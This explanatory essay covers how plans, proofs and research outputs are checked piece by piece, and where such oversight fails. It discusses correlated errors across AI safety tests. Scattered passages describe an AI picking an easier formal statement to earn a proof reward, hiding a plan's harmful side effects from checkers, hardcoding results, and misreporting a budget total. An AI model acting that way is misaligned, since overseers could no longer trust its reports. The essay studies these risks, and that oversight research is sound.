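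Lean also differs from ordinary checking because its kernel applies fixed rules, while a human or AI judge has to use judgement. Its success might therefore come from a nearly infallible checker rather than from well-stated premises. But the two are connected, because a program can apply fixed rules only to statements that are already exact. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that stated premises helped fallible models find errors in ordinary prose, which suggests that the premises have some value of their own. The gains there were much smaller and came with more false alarms, so exact premises probably account for only part of Lean's advantage.

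### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It says that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

If the author forgot to exclude −2, −4 and so on, the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. If the author wrongly defined ζ as a function that never equals zero, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short, valid proof that had nothing to do with prime numbers. A sign error in a definition could cause a similar problem, because Lean would check a proof about the wrong object.

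In this case, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement came from the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). After the proof appeared, the community put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People therefore had to trust a short statement and the library definitions behind it, while software checked the 17 million lines of code.

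If an AI system writes both the formal statement and the proof, and earns a reward whenever Lean accepts them, it can gain by choosing a statement that looks right but is easier to prove. Checking the proof more carefully would not help. Somebody has to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question, which Lean cannot do.

A verified proof can also fail to explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a guide to the Riemann proof in the style of conventional number theory. By 22 November it was 265 pages long. It reduces the argument's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and lists the parts still to be written up.

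## Plans: steps that are each sound and fail together

A later step in a plan can undo an earlier one that achieved what its author intended, whereas nothing later in a Lean proof can make an accepted theorem false. Steps also share limits such as a budget or the hours in a day, so a hotel that is affordable by itself may be too expensive alongside the flights. People judge a plan by its outcome, which a checker cannot look up because it has not happened yet.

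### Three blocks and two subgoals

The AI researcher Gerald Sussman described the standard example, now called the Sussman anomaly, in the early 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Many planning programs of the period would split this goal into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and finish one before starting the other.

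Suppose the program starts with the subgoal "A on B". It moves C to the table, then A onto B, which completes the subgoal. Next it has to put B on C, but A is now on top of B, so it must take A off again, undoing the first subgoal.

Starting with "B on C" works no better. Nothing is on top of B or C, so a single move completes the subgoal. But C is still on A, so the tower now has A at the bottom and B at the top. To free A, the program has to take B off C.

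Suppose two checkers judge the two subplans separately, each with a picture of the starting position. One receives "C to the table, then A onto B" and the other receives "B onto C". Both would be right to approve, because each subplan works from that position. But the combined plan fails in either order. If the longer subplan goes first, B is stuck under A and can't be moved onto C. If the shorter one goes first, C is stuck under B and can't be moved to the table.

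The shortest solution switches between the subgoals. The robot starts work on "A on B" by moving C to the table, completes "B on C" by moving B onto C, and then returns to "A on B" by moving A onto B.

### What a program can check

A checker can still split this problem, but by moves instead of subgoals. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, introduced a way of describing actions that many later systems adopted. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it happens, and effects, the changes it makes. A program can then validate a plan by taking each move in turn, checking its preconditions and updating the position.

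| Move | Preconditions | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | C on A, with A and B on the table |
| C to the table | Nothing on C | A, B and C on the table |
| B onto C | Nothing on B or C | B on C, with A and C on the table |
| A onto B | Nothing on A or B | A on B, B on C |

A separate checker could check each row, given only the previous position, the move and the rules. The position contains everything about the earlier moves that still matters, much as Lean's kernel needs only the statement of a proved theorem to use it in a later proof. The plan passes only if every move is legal and the last position meets the goal.

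Shared limits fit the same scheme if the position includes the money and time remaining. *TravelEval* (2026) describes a case where nobody kept this running total. A Gemini model planned a trip with a limit of 3,000 yuan and reported a total cost of 2,930 yuan, but the items it listed came to 5,420 yuan. Someone checking one item would have had no reason to object, and someone checking only the reported total would have passed the plan. A program that adds up the items finds the mistake.

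This kind of validation needs an exact and complete model of what each action requires and changes. Such a model exists for blocks on a table but not for a new transit system. Without one, a judge has to predict what each step will do under the conditions that earlier steps create. If the prediction for an early step is wrong, every later check starts from the wrong conditions.

### TravelPlanner's two scores

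Travel planning is more realistic than stacking blocks, but a program can still check much of it. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests and a database of nearly four million records, mostly flights. One easy request, quoted in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400.

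A language model converts each finished plan into a structured form, and scripts then check it. Eight constraints are matters of common sense, such as not visiting the same attraction twice. Up to four more come from the traveller, such as the budget or the type of room. Xie and colleagues scored the same plans in two ways:

share of constraints met = constraints met across all plans ÷ constraints that apply to those plans,

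final pass rate = plans that meet every constraint ÷ all plans.

The first score is additive and the second is conjunctive. The table gives both for GPT-4-Turbo, the best model they tested, on 1,000 requests.

| Setting | Common-sense constraints met | Traveller's constraints met | Plans meeting all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model receives the relevant information | 80.6% | 44.3% | 4.4% |
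| Model finds the information itself | 63.3% | 10.5% | 0.6% |

A simple program that aimed for the lowest cost met 52.4% of the travellers' constraints, more than GPT-4-Turbo did, but none of its plans passed.

Simple arithmetic can account for much of the gap between the two scores, which might otherwise suggest that the steps interfere with one another. Any long list of imperfectly met requirements produces a gap like this, even if the requirements are unrelated. Xie and colleagues reported how often GPT-4-Turbo met each common-sense constraint at three levels of difficulty. If failures were independent, multiplying those rates would give about 12% of plans meeting all eight constraints. The actual figure was 15.2%.

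The constraints that failed most often are better evidence of interaction, though still mixed. When GPT-4-Turbo had the relevant information, its route between cities was reasonable in at least 99% of plans, but it kept to the budget in only 25% to 37% and met hotels' minimum-stay rules in 29% to 37%. Xie and colleagues call these two constraints global, because a planner has to consider how a decision will affect the rest of the trip. However, GPT-4-Turbo met room rules, such as whether a room allows pets, in only 32% to 44% of plans, even though these rules depend on a single booking.

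### Results from 2025 and 2026

Systems built for the task have since come close to solving TravelPlanner. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) describes Mind Evolution, in which a model writes many plans, then combines and refines them over several rounds. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, this method solved 95.6% of the requests, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the rest. Taking the best of up to 800 independent attempts by Flash solved only 55.6%.

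A program guides this search by evaluating the plans. The 2025 survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes the method as suited to planning problems that are hard to formalise but easy to evaluate. The method's success therefore shows how useful automatic checking can be where the rules are known, but not how well anyone could judge a plan without such rules.

Automatic checks can also serve as a training reward. In *CARL*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on only 45 requests. A reward for successful plans raised the final pass rate from 2.2% to 45.0%. Adding a reward for letting the constraints influence the output raised it to 56.1%.

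*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the planning itself. It plans transport, meals, attractions and accommodation separately, each with its own constraints. A coordinating step then checks shared limits, such as the budget, and sends failed combinations back for revision. The next table compares these results with GPT-4-Turbo's on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, with the relevant information supplied.

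| System | Common-sense constraints met | Traveller's constraints met | Plans meeting all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, tested by Xie and colleagues | 80.4% | 47.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by Qi and colleagues | 97.3% | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Behavior Forest, by Yuan and colleagues | 99.4% | 93.8% | 94.4% |

When Behavior Forest had to find its own information, 91.7% of its plans passed, compared with 75.6% without the coordinating step. Separate planning therefore worked for most trips, and checking the shared limits fixed many of the others. However, removing the step that ranks candidate subplans lowered the pass rate almost as much, to 77.8%. The experiment tested how to produce plans, so it is only indirect evidence about how to judge them.

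Newer benchmarks still find faults between individually acceptable items. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests planning for groups, missing transport within a city was by far the most common error that made a plan invalid. *VeriTrip* (2026) reports that reasoning models can focus so much on checking facts that they neglect constraints on the whole trip. If this is right, carefully checking a plan claim by claim can distract from its most important problems.

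Interaction is not always the main difficulty, though. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI agents on 533 solvable travel requests and 267 impossible ones. A program scored every plan on criteria such as whether the bookings exist, the traveller can get from place to place in time, and the total is within budget. The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully acceptable plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, while the median agent did so for 6.6%.

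GPT-5.6 passed all but one of these criteria at least 86.7% of the time. It fully met needs that the request implied but did not state, such as suitable facilities for someone travelling with children, on only 46.3% of the requests where they applied. Weaker agents failed the check on travel times much more often, and the worst of them failed it 93.8% of the time.

The TREK program could detect unmet needs because the researchers had already listed the facilities that each kind of traveller requires. A judge without that list would have to work out those requirements first. Checking every stated requirement correctly would not reveal one that nobody had written down.

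### Judging whether a plan is safe

There is no complete list of the ways a plan could cause harm. In one dataset from Shi and colleagues' study of AI help for human raters, raters had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Steps that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. To take an invented example, a robot can safely lay a tea towel on a cold hob or switch on an empty one, but doing both could start a fire.

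On detailed unsafe plans, the majority answer of three unaided raters was right 89.7% of the time. When Gemini divided the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, accuracy fell to 84.9%, which means errors rose by almost half. With Sonnet's list of possible answers instead, accuracy was 81.2%.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy on safe plans. With subtasks, overall accuracy on the dataset's test items fell only slightly, from 84.7% to 84.1%. That figure weights refusing a harmless task and approving a dangerous one equally, so it doesn't show the change that matters most for safety. The pattern suggests that help made raters more willing to approve plans, not simply worse at judging them.

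The models' answers fit that explanation. Among tasks that specified the objects and actions, excluding long ones, unaided raters refused 20 unsafe tasks that Gemini accepted, and Gemini refused eight that the raters accepted. For Sonnet, the figures were 48 and two. The models' confidence did not reliably reveal these mistakes either. Gemini gave the same wrong answer all five times in 18 cases where the raters were right to refuse, and Sonnet did so in 39.

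The drop from 89.7% to 84.9% is still weak evidence about splitting, because only 11 raters worked unaided on this dataset, compared with 43 who had subtasks. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For example, Shi and colleagues mention a task to "slice the potato without guidance", which is labelled as one the robot should refuse. Raters with subtasks could still see the whole task, so the experiment does not show what would happen if each rater saw only one step.

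### What remains extrapolation

None of these studies compares judges who see isolated steps with judges who see a whole plan, and then checks both against the results of carrying out the plan. The travel benchmarks test planners, using software to judge the plans by known rules. The household-robot experiment tests how people respond to AI help on fairly simple tasks. There is therefore very little evidence about overseeing long plans with uncertain effects, such as an economic policy.

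Predictions about such plans rely on evidence from other kinds of work. The blocks problem and Ought's film-review experiment suggest that checkers working separately would miss failures that arise between steps. The success of Lean and the more modest gains from premise graphs suggest that checkers would do better if authors stated what each step requires, what it changes and how much of any shared budget it uses. Both predictions are plausible, but the planning studies did not test either one on plans with uncertain effects.

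Stating the effects would also create a new weakness if the AI system that wrote the plan supplied them, because it could leave out a harmful side effect and checkers who relied on its description would approve every step. Similarly, an AI system could choose a formal statement that is easier to prove than the original question. For a plan, however, the correct description depends on how the world will respond, which even an honest author may not know.

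Carrying out a plan in stages would reduce how much an overseer has to predict. After each stage, the overseer could check the actual situation and decide whether the next step still made sense. This helps little if an early step is irreversible or if its effects take years to appear.

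## Research and professional work graded criterion by criterion

Experts can often list most of what a good piece of work should contain, even though nobody can list every way a plan could cause harm. A rubric is such a list, with separate criteria that a person or an AI model uses to grade the work. Researchers now use rubrics to grade AI-written legal documents, business analyses and scientific papers. These are much closer to the work that Ought hoped to evaluate in parts than chatbot biographies are.

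### PaperBench's tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The agents must write all the code themselves, without looking at the original authors' code. Grading a single attempt can take an expert tens of hours.

Starace and colleagues broke each replication into a tree of criteria to make the grading manageable. The top of the tree requires the agent to have reproduced the paper's main contributions. Each level below divides this into narrower requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such criteria. One of each paper's original authors helped write its tree, which took several weeks per paper.

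The criteria at the ends of the branches ask whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results match the paper's. Each gets a pass or a fail, and a weighted average carries the verdicts up the tree. Suppose a branch gives a weight of 1 to writing the code, 1 to running it and 2 to matching the result. A submission whose code runs but produces a different result scores

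(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = 50%.

This additive score gives credit for partial progress. Someone who wants to know whether the agent replicated the result needs a verdict that requires every criterion to be met, and this submission would fail under that standard.

The weights also stop repetitive criteria from dominating the score. Akinwande and colleagues found that the 1,963 criteria in one rubric follow only 45 templates, and that one template accounts for 77% of the criteria.

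Replication suits criterion-by-criterion grading because the paper is already finished and its author can say which results matter. Later criteria rely on earlier ones, but the rubrics don't record which depend on which, and Starace and colleagues suggest adding a dependency graph.

An AI judge graded each criterion separately. It agreed with human graders on 83% of the criteria and cost about $66 per submission, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert. When grading a result, it saw the output files but not the source code, so it might credit a figure that the agent had typed into the program instead of computing. Other criteria cover the code, but the figure would still raise the average score. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes in rubrics this large.

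### Fewer questions for each judge

Akinwande and colleagues used some of these graded replications to test whether a judge does better when it answers fewer questions at a time. They first asked the judge for all the verdicts in one call (one prompt and one reply), then divided the criteria among several calls. Every call included the submission. Because several calls use more computation than one, they also tried a single call with a larger computation budget, intended to match the total across the several calls, and instructed the judge to work through the criteria one by one.

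They compared the verdicts with experts' grades using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows the main results for different versions of Anthropic's Claude. The clinical questions are about whether flaws in a trial could have biased its findings.

| Work | Judge | Criteria | One call | One call, larger budget | Divided among calls |
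|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication of an AI paper | Opus 4.8 | 116 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Legal documents | Opus 4.8 | 12 or more | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clinical trials | Haiku 4.5 | up to 22 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Clinical trials | Sonnet 4.6 | up to 22 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Biographies from *FActScore* | Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The replication shows by far the largest gain. The gain on legal tasks over the larger budget is only just distinguishable from chance and is based on 13 tasks. On clinical trials, dividing the questions helped only Haiku, the weakest judge. For Opus 4.8, it was about 0.05 worse than giving a single call more budget.

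Dividing the criteria could also make up for a weaker judge. On the same replication, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 with the criteria divided, while the stronger Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 when it graded them all at once and 0.75 with the larger budget. But division was not enough when the task was too hard for the judge. On another replication, with 174 criteria, it raised Sonnet's kappa from 0.05 to 0.17, which is still poor agreement.

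The output limits were not equal in the largest test. The single call could produce at most 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while each of the 116 separate calls could produce 1,500. Sonnet's results suggest that the extra output does not explain the whole gain. Its best score, 0.86, came from groups of 32 criteria, which took four calls with a combined limit of 6,000 tokens. It scored 0.73 with one criterion per call and 0.70 with a single call. The groups of 32 also needed about a twenty-third as much input as one criterion per call, because the judge read the submission only four times.

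### Why connected work gained most

Dividing the decisions helped most on the replication, where answering each question requires understanding a large submission. It made almost no difference to the biographies and did not help with bundles of up to 64 unrelated code changes, which a single judge handled without losing accuracy. This is the opposite of what one might expect from Simon's account of complex systems, in which people can safely separate parts that have little to do with one another.

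Grading criterion by criterion helps because every judge still has the whole work. Dividing the decisions doesn't break the connections between its parts, and it leaves each judge more attention for following them. Separate grading helps less with independent facts, because a judge can settle each one quickly even when there are many.

This pattern comes from comparing a few datasets that also differ in length and difficulty, and the clinical trials fit it only partly. Human assessors usually drew on the whole study to answer the questions about each trial, and cited a single supporting paragraph only 13% of the time. Yet the stronger models gained nothing from dividing the decisions, apparently because they could handle all 22 questions at once. Dividing the decisions therefore seems to help when the work is closely connected and has more questions than the judge can handle at once.

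Akinwande and colleagues think that an overloaded judge guesses on some criteria without examining them. They asked Sonnet to report which criteria it had checked. On two replications, it reported leaving 84% and 73% of them unchecked, and it wrongly rejected most of the criteria that the submissions met. But on the replication with 116 criteria, it reported checking them all and still wrongly rejected 29% of those that the submission met. Either overload can also harm judgement in other ways, or Sonnet's reports were inaccurate.

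Splitting single criteria further mostly did not help. A model broke each criterion into two to four smaller checks and judged each one against the submission. A final call then combined the answers without rereading the submission. With Sonnet as the judge, splitting raised kappa by 0.12 on one replication but lowered it by 0.10 on legal documents and by 0.17 on clinical trials. With Opus 4.8, splitting made no difference on the same replication and lowered kappa by 0.15 on legal documents. Starace and colleagues had predicted that more reliable judges would need less finely divided rubrics.

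Dividing the decisions also made judges harder to mislead with a favourable cover note, but it only partly protected them when the note argued persuasively for every criterion.

None of this helps an overseer who cannot take in the whole submission.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still misjudge the work if the criteria miss something important. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this with 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the source of the legal grades that Akinwande and colleagues used. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good and intermediate versions of 30 pieces of legal work, varying qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. For each piece, a lawyer either scored the three versions against an expert-written rubric or chose the better one in each pair.

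The lawyers chose the version meant to be better in 66.9% of the direct comparisons. It got the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring one version with the rubric. When Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements on each task, the average correlation with the intended ranking was 0.91 for direct comparisons and 0.15 for rubric scores. The two versions received the same score on about three-quarters of individual criteria.

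Much of this advantage may come from length, since the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge new pairs in which the weaker version was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would have been right roughly 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. Some of the extra length may reflect real thoroughness, so this adjustment may be too large. The rubrics may also have done badly because they were not designed to measure the qualities that the experiment varied. The study is therefore only moderate evidence that experts can recognise quality that a list of criteria misses.

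Evidence from science supports the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose a follow-up to one of their own papers and state what it would have to achieve. Unlike a replication, a follow-up has no finished paper from which to take the criteria. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and an AI judge graded the papers on the scientists' criteria and on integrity, such as whether the reported numbers matched the experimental records.

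The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of the criteria about the follow-up itself. The same model was also the judge and might have favoured its own work. Even so, none of the 135 papers met every criterion. The best agent therefore looks close to success under an additive score, but it failed every time if a paper must meet all the criteria.

Lee and colleagues also asked each of the original authors to review three of the AI-written papers, without telling them which agent had written each paper. They then compared the authors' individual comments with the rubrics and the AI judge's verdicts. The last column follows from the two before it.

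| Question put to the scientist | Comments | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered | Covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Does it approach the original paper's quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The rubrics worked very well for the question they were designed to answer, but much worse for judging whether the paper was good science, which is harder to specify in advance. Lee and colleagues suggest turning the scientists' comments into new criteria. This should help when later papers have the same weaknesses, but a more capable agent may produce weaknesses that nobody has described yet.

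Experts can also disagree about what belongs in a rubric, and different reasonable rubrics can lead to very different verdicts. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics and scored answers to business cases before seeing automatically generated rubrics and scores. They found all the automatic rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, but only 40% of the automatic scores fell within 10 percentage points of the human ones. In one case, graders using different rubrics gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

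A rubric can also reward work that only looks right. For *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), reviewers checked 3,851 AI-graded answers and found about 11% of the evaluations incorrect. The AI grader was too lenient towards answers that followed the expected steps with faulty reasoning, and too harsh on valid methods that the rubric did not mention. Penalising unlisted methods could be especially damaging when the AI system being graded knows more than the people who wrote the rubric.

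Better judges would not solve these problems. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that people chose the better of two answers 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but struggled with model-written ones. The main limit was the quality of the rubric, not the evaluator's reasoning. Factored evaluation of this kind therefore depends on someone who understands the work well enough to say what it should contain.

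### Checking papers without a list of criteria

Many claims in a research report cite a source, so fact-checking can cover part of the report without a custom rubric. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports could not be verified from their citations. One report said a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. A checker needs only the sentence and the cited page to find this error.

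Specialised claims are harder to check. *DeepFact* (2026) found that even experts in the subject were unreliable at labelling claims in AI-written research reports. It therefore let people and AI systems challenge existing labels and revise them when someone produced better evidence. The resulting checker outperformed other fact-checkers, but it can only compare claims with published literature and can't run an experiment to test whether a new result is true.

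Reports of new results can also combine correct information wrongly. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A checker that looked only for the number would accept almost all of them. A chatbot makes the same kind of error when it combines true facts about two people with the same name. A stricter program traced each number to the result it was supposed to describe, and the claims it approved were nearly always sound. But it also failed to approve many claims that people could trace, so its failure to approve a claim was not good evidence that the claim was false.

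Google's Paper Assistant Tool searches whole papers for mistakes and divides the decisions much as Akinwande and colleagues did. It splits a paper into segments and assigns each to an AI reviewer that can still read the full paper. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers that contained 29 known errors in proofs or equations. The tool found 26 of the errors, while a single call to the same model found 16. However, the tool used more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of dividing the work. The published scores also do not count false alarms.

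False alarms were a problem when authors used the tool before submitting to two conferences. Of the 733 who answered a survey at ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35% said it had found significant gaps in their theory. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 12% of 124 respondents said the same. But only 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC described its comments as mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes flagged correct proofs as incorrect.

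*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both false alarms and missed errors by an AI checker. People confirmed 263 of the 316 problems the checker had flagged in 60 published papers, or 83%. The checker found 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had inserted, doing somewhat better on formulas (67%) than on cross-references (54%).

Less careful checking can make the verdict useless. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one of them reported errors in nearly all. A conjunctive rule based on such a checker would reject almost the entire literature. A person can still use a list of possible errors, but only if they investigate each one and can tell which are real.

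### Correct findings, wrong conclusion

Papers that pass every check can still support a wrong conclusion if their errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues apply this argument to deciding whether to deploy a new AI system, which requires using many studies to estimate the probability that the system is pursuing a hidden goal.

Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each of two safety tests. If the tests mislead independently, it will pass both with probability

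0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If the tests share a flaw, so that any unsafe system that passes one also passes the other, the probability is 5%. The second test then adds nothing. For cases in between, with a correlation of φ between the tests' errors,

P(both tests mislead) = 0.05² + φ × 0.05 × 0.95.

At φ = 0.5 this is about 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent tests.

The mistake affects the final estimate. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% probability that the system is unsafe, and safe systems always pass. After two passes, that probability should fall to about 0.06% if the tests are independent, but only to 1.2% if they share the flaw. The error grows with the number of tests. If ten tests share the flaw, the chance that they all mislead is still 5%, but an assessor who treats them as independent will put it at about one in ten trillion.

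A grader could check the design, data and stated error rate of every test and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the multiplication. Factual precision avoids this problem because it is an average, and errors that occur together make an average less predictable without changing its expected value.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents may make the same mistakes because they share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods and assumptions. Some of these overlaps are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not.

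Comparing the studies two at a time may not reveal the links either. For example, three tests might have four equally likely outcomes: only the first misleads, only the second does, only the third does, or all three do. Each test misleads half the time, and any two are independent, but all three mislead together 25% of the time instead of the 12.5% expected under full independence.

Human research has the same weakness, and science has made progress anyway. Bowkis and colleagues reply that scientists often discover such errors through later work, whereas an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is theoretical, and its practical importance depends on how strongly the errors are linked and how many studies the conclusion needs, since a single decisive experiment would not have to be combined with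 others.

One possible reply is to record the links. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each statement depends on others. In the example, the assessor would list the shared flaw as a separate possibility and estimate its probability once, instead of counting each test as new evidence against the flaw. This resembles a premise graph with probabilities added, and it works only for links that someone has thought of.

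Researchers could also look for evidence with different weaknesses. Adding a third test with its own independent 5% error rate would reduce the chance that all the tests mislead from 5% to 0.25%, while adding more tests with the shared flaw could not reduce it below 5%. But it may be hard to know that a test is independent, especially if the same AI system designed all of them.

A rubric could ask directly which assumptions the studies share. That question has to go to a judge who sees all the studies, so it can be used when the grading is split into separate criteria, but not when the studies are split among judges. The judge may still overlook an assumption that the whole field takes for granted.

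Using fewer studies would leave fewer links to model. An AI agent could select the most important papers, but the assessor would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and its success would determine the new papers' score. People could read and check this short collection more easily. However, the score measures faithfulness to the original research, so high-scoring papers would repeat any mistake the originals shared.

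Bowkis and colleagues also call for new oversight protocols that handle linked uncertainties. They suggest testing these protocols with a form of sandwiching in which non-experts judge problems where the pieces of evidence are linked in complicated ways.
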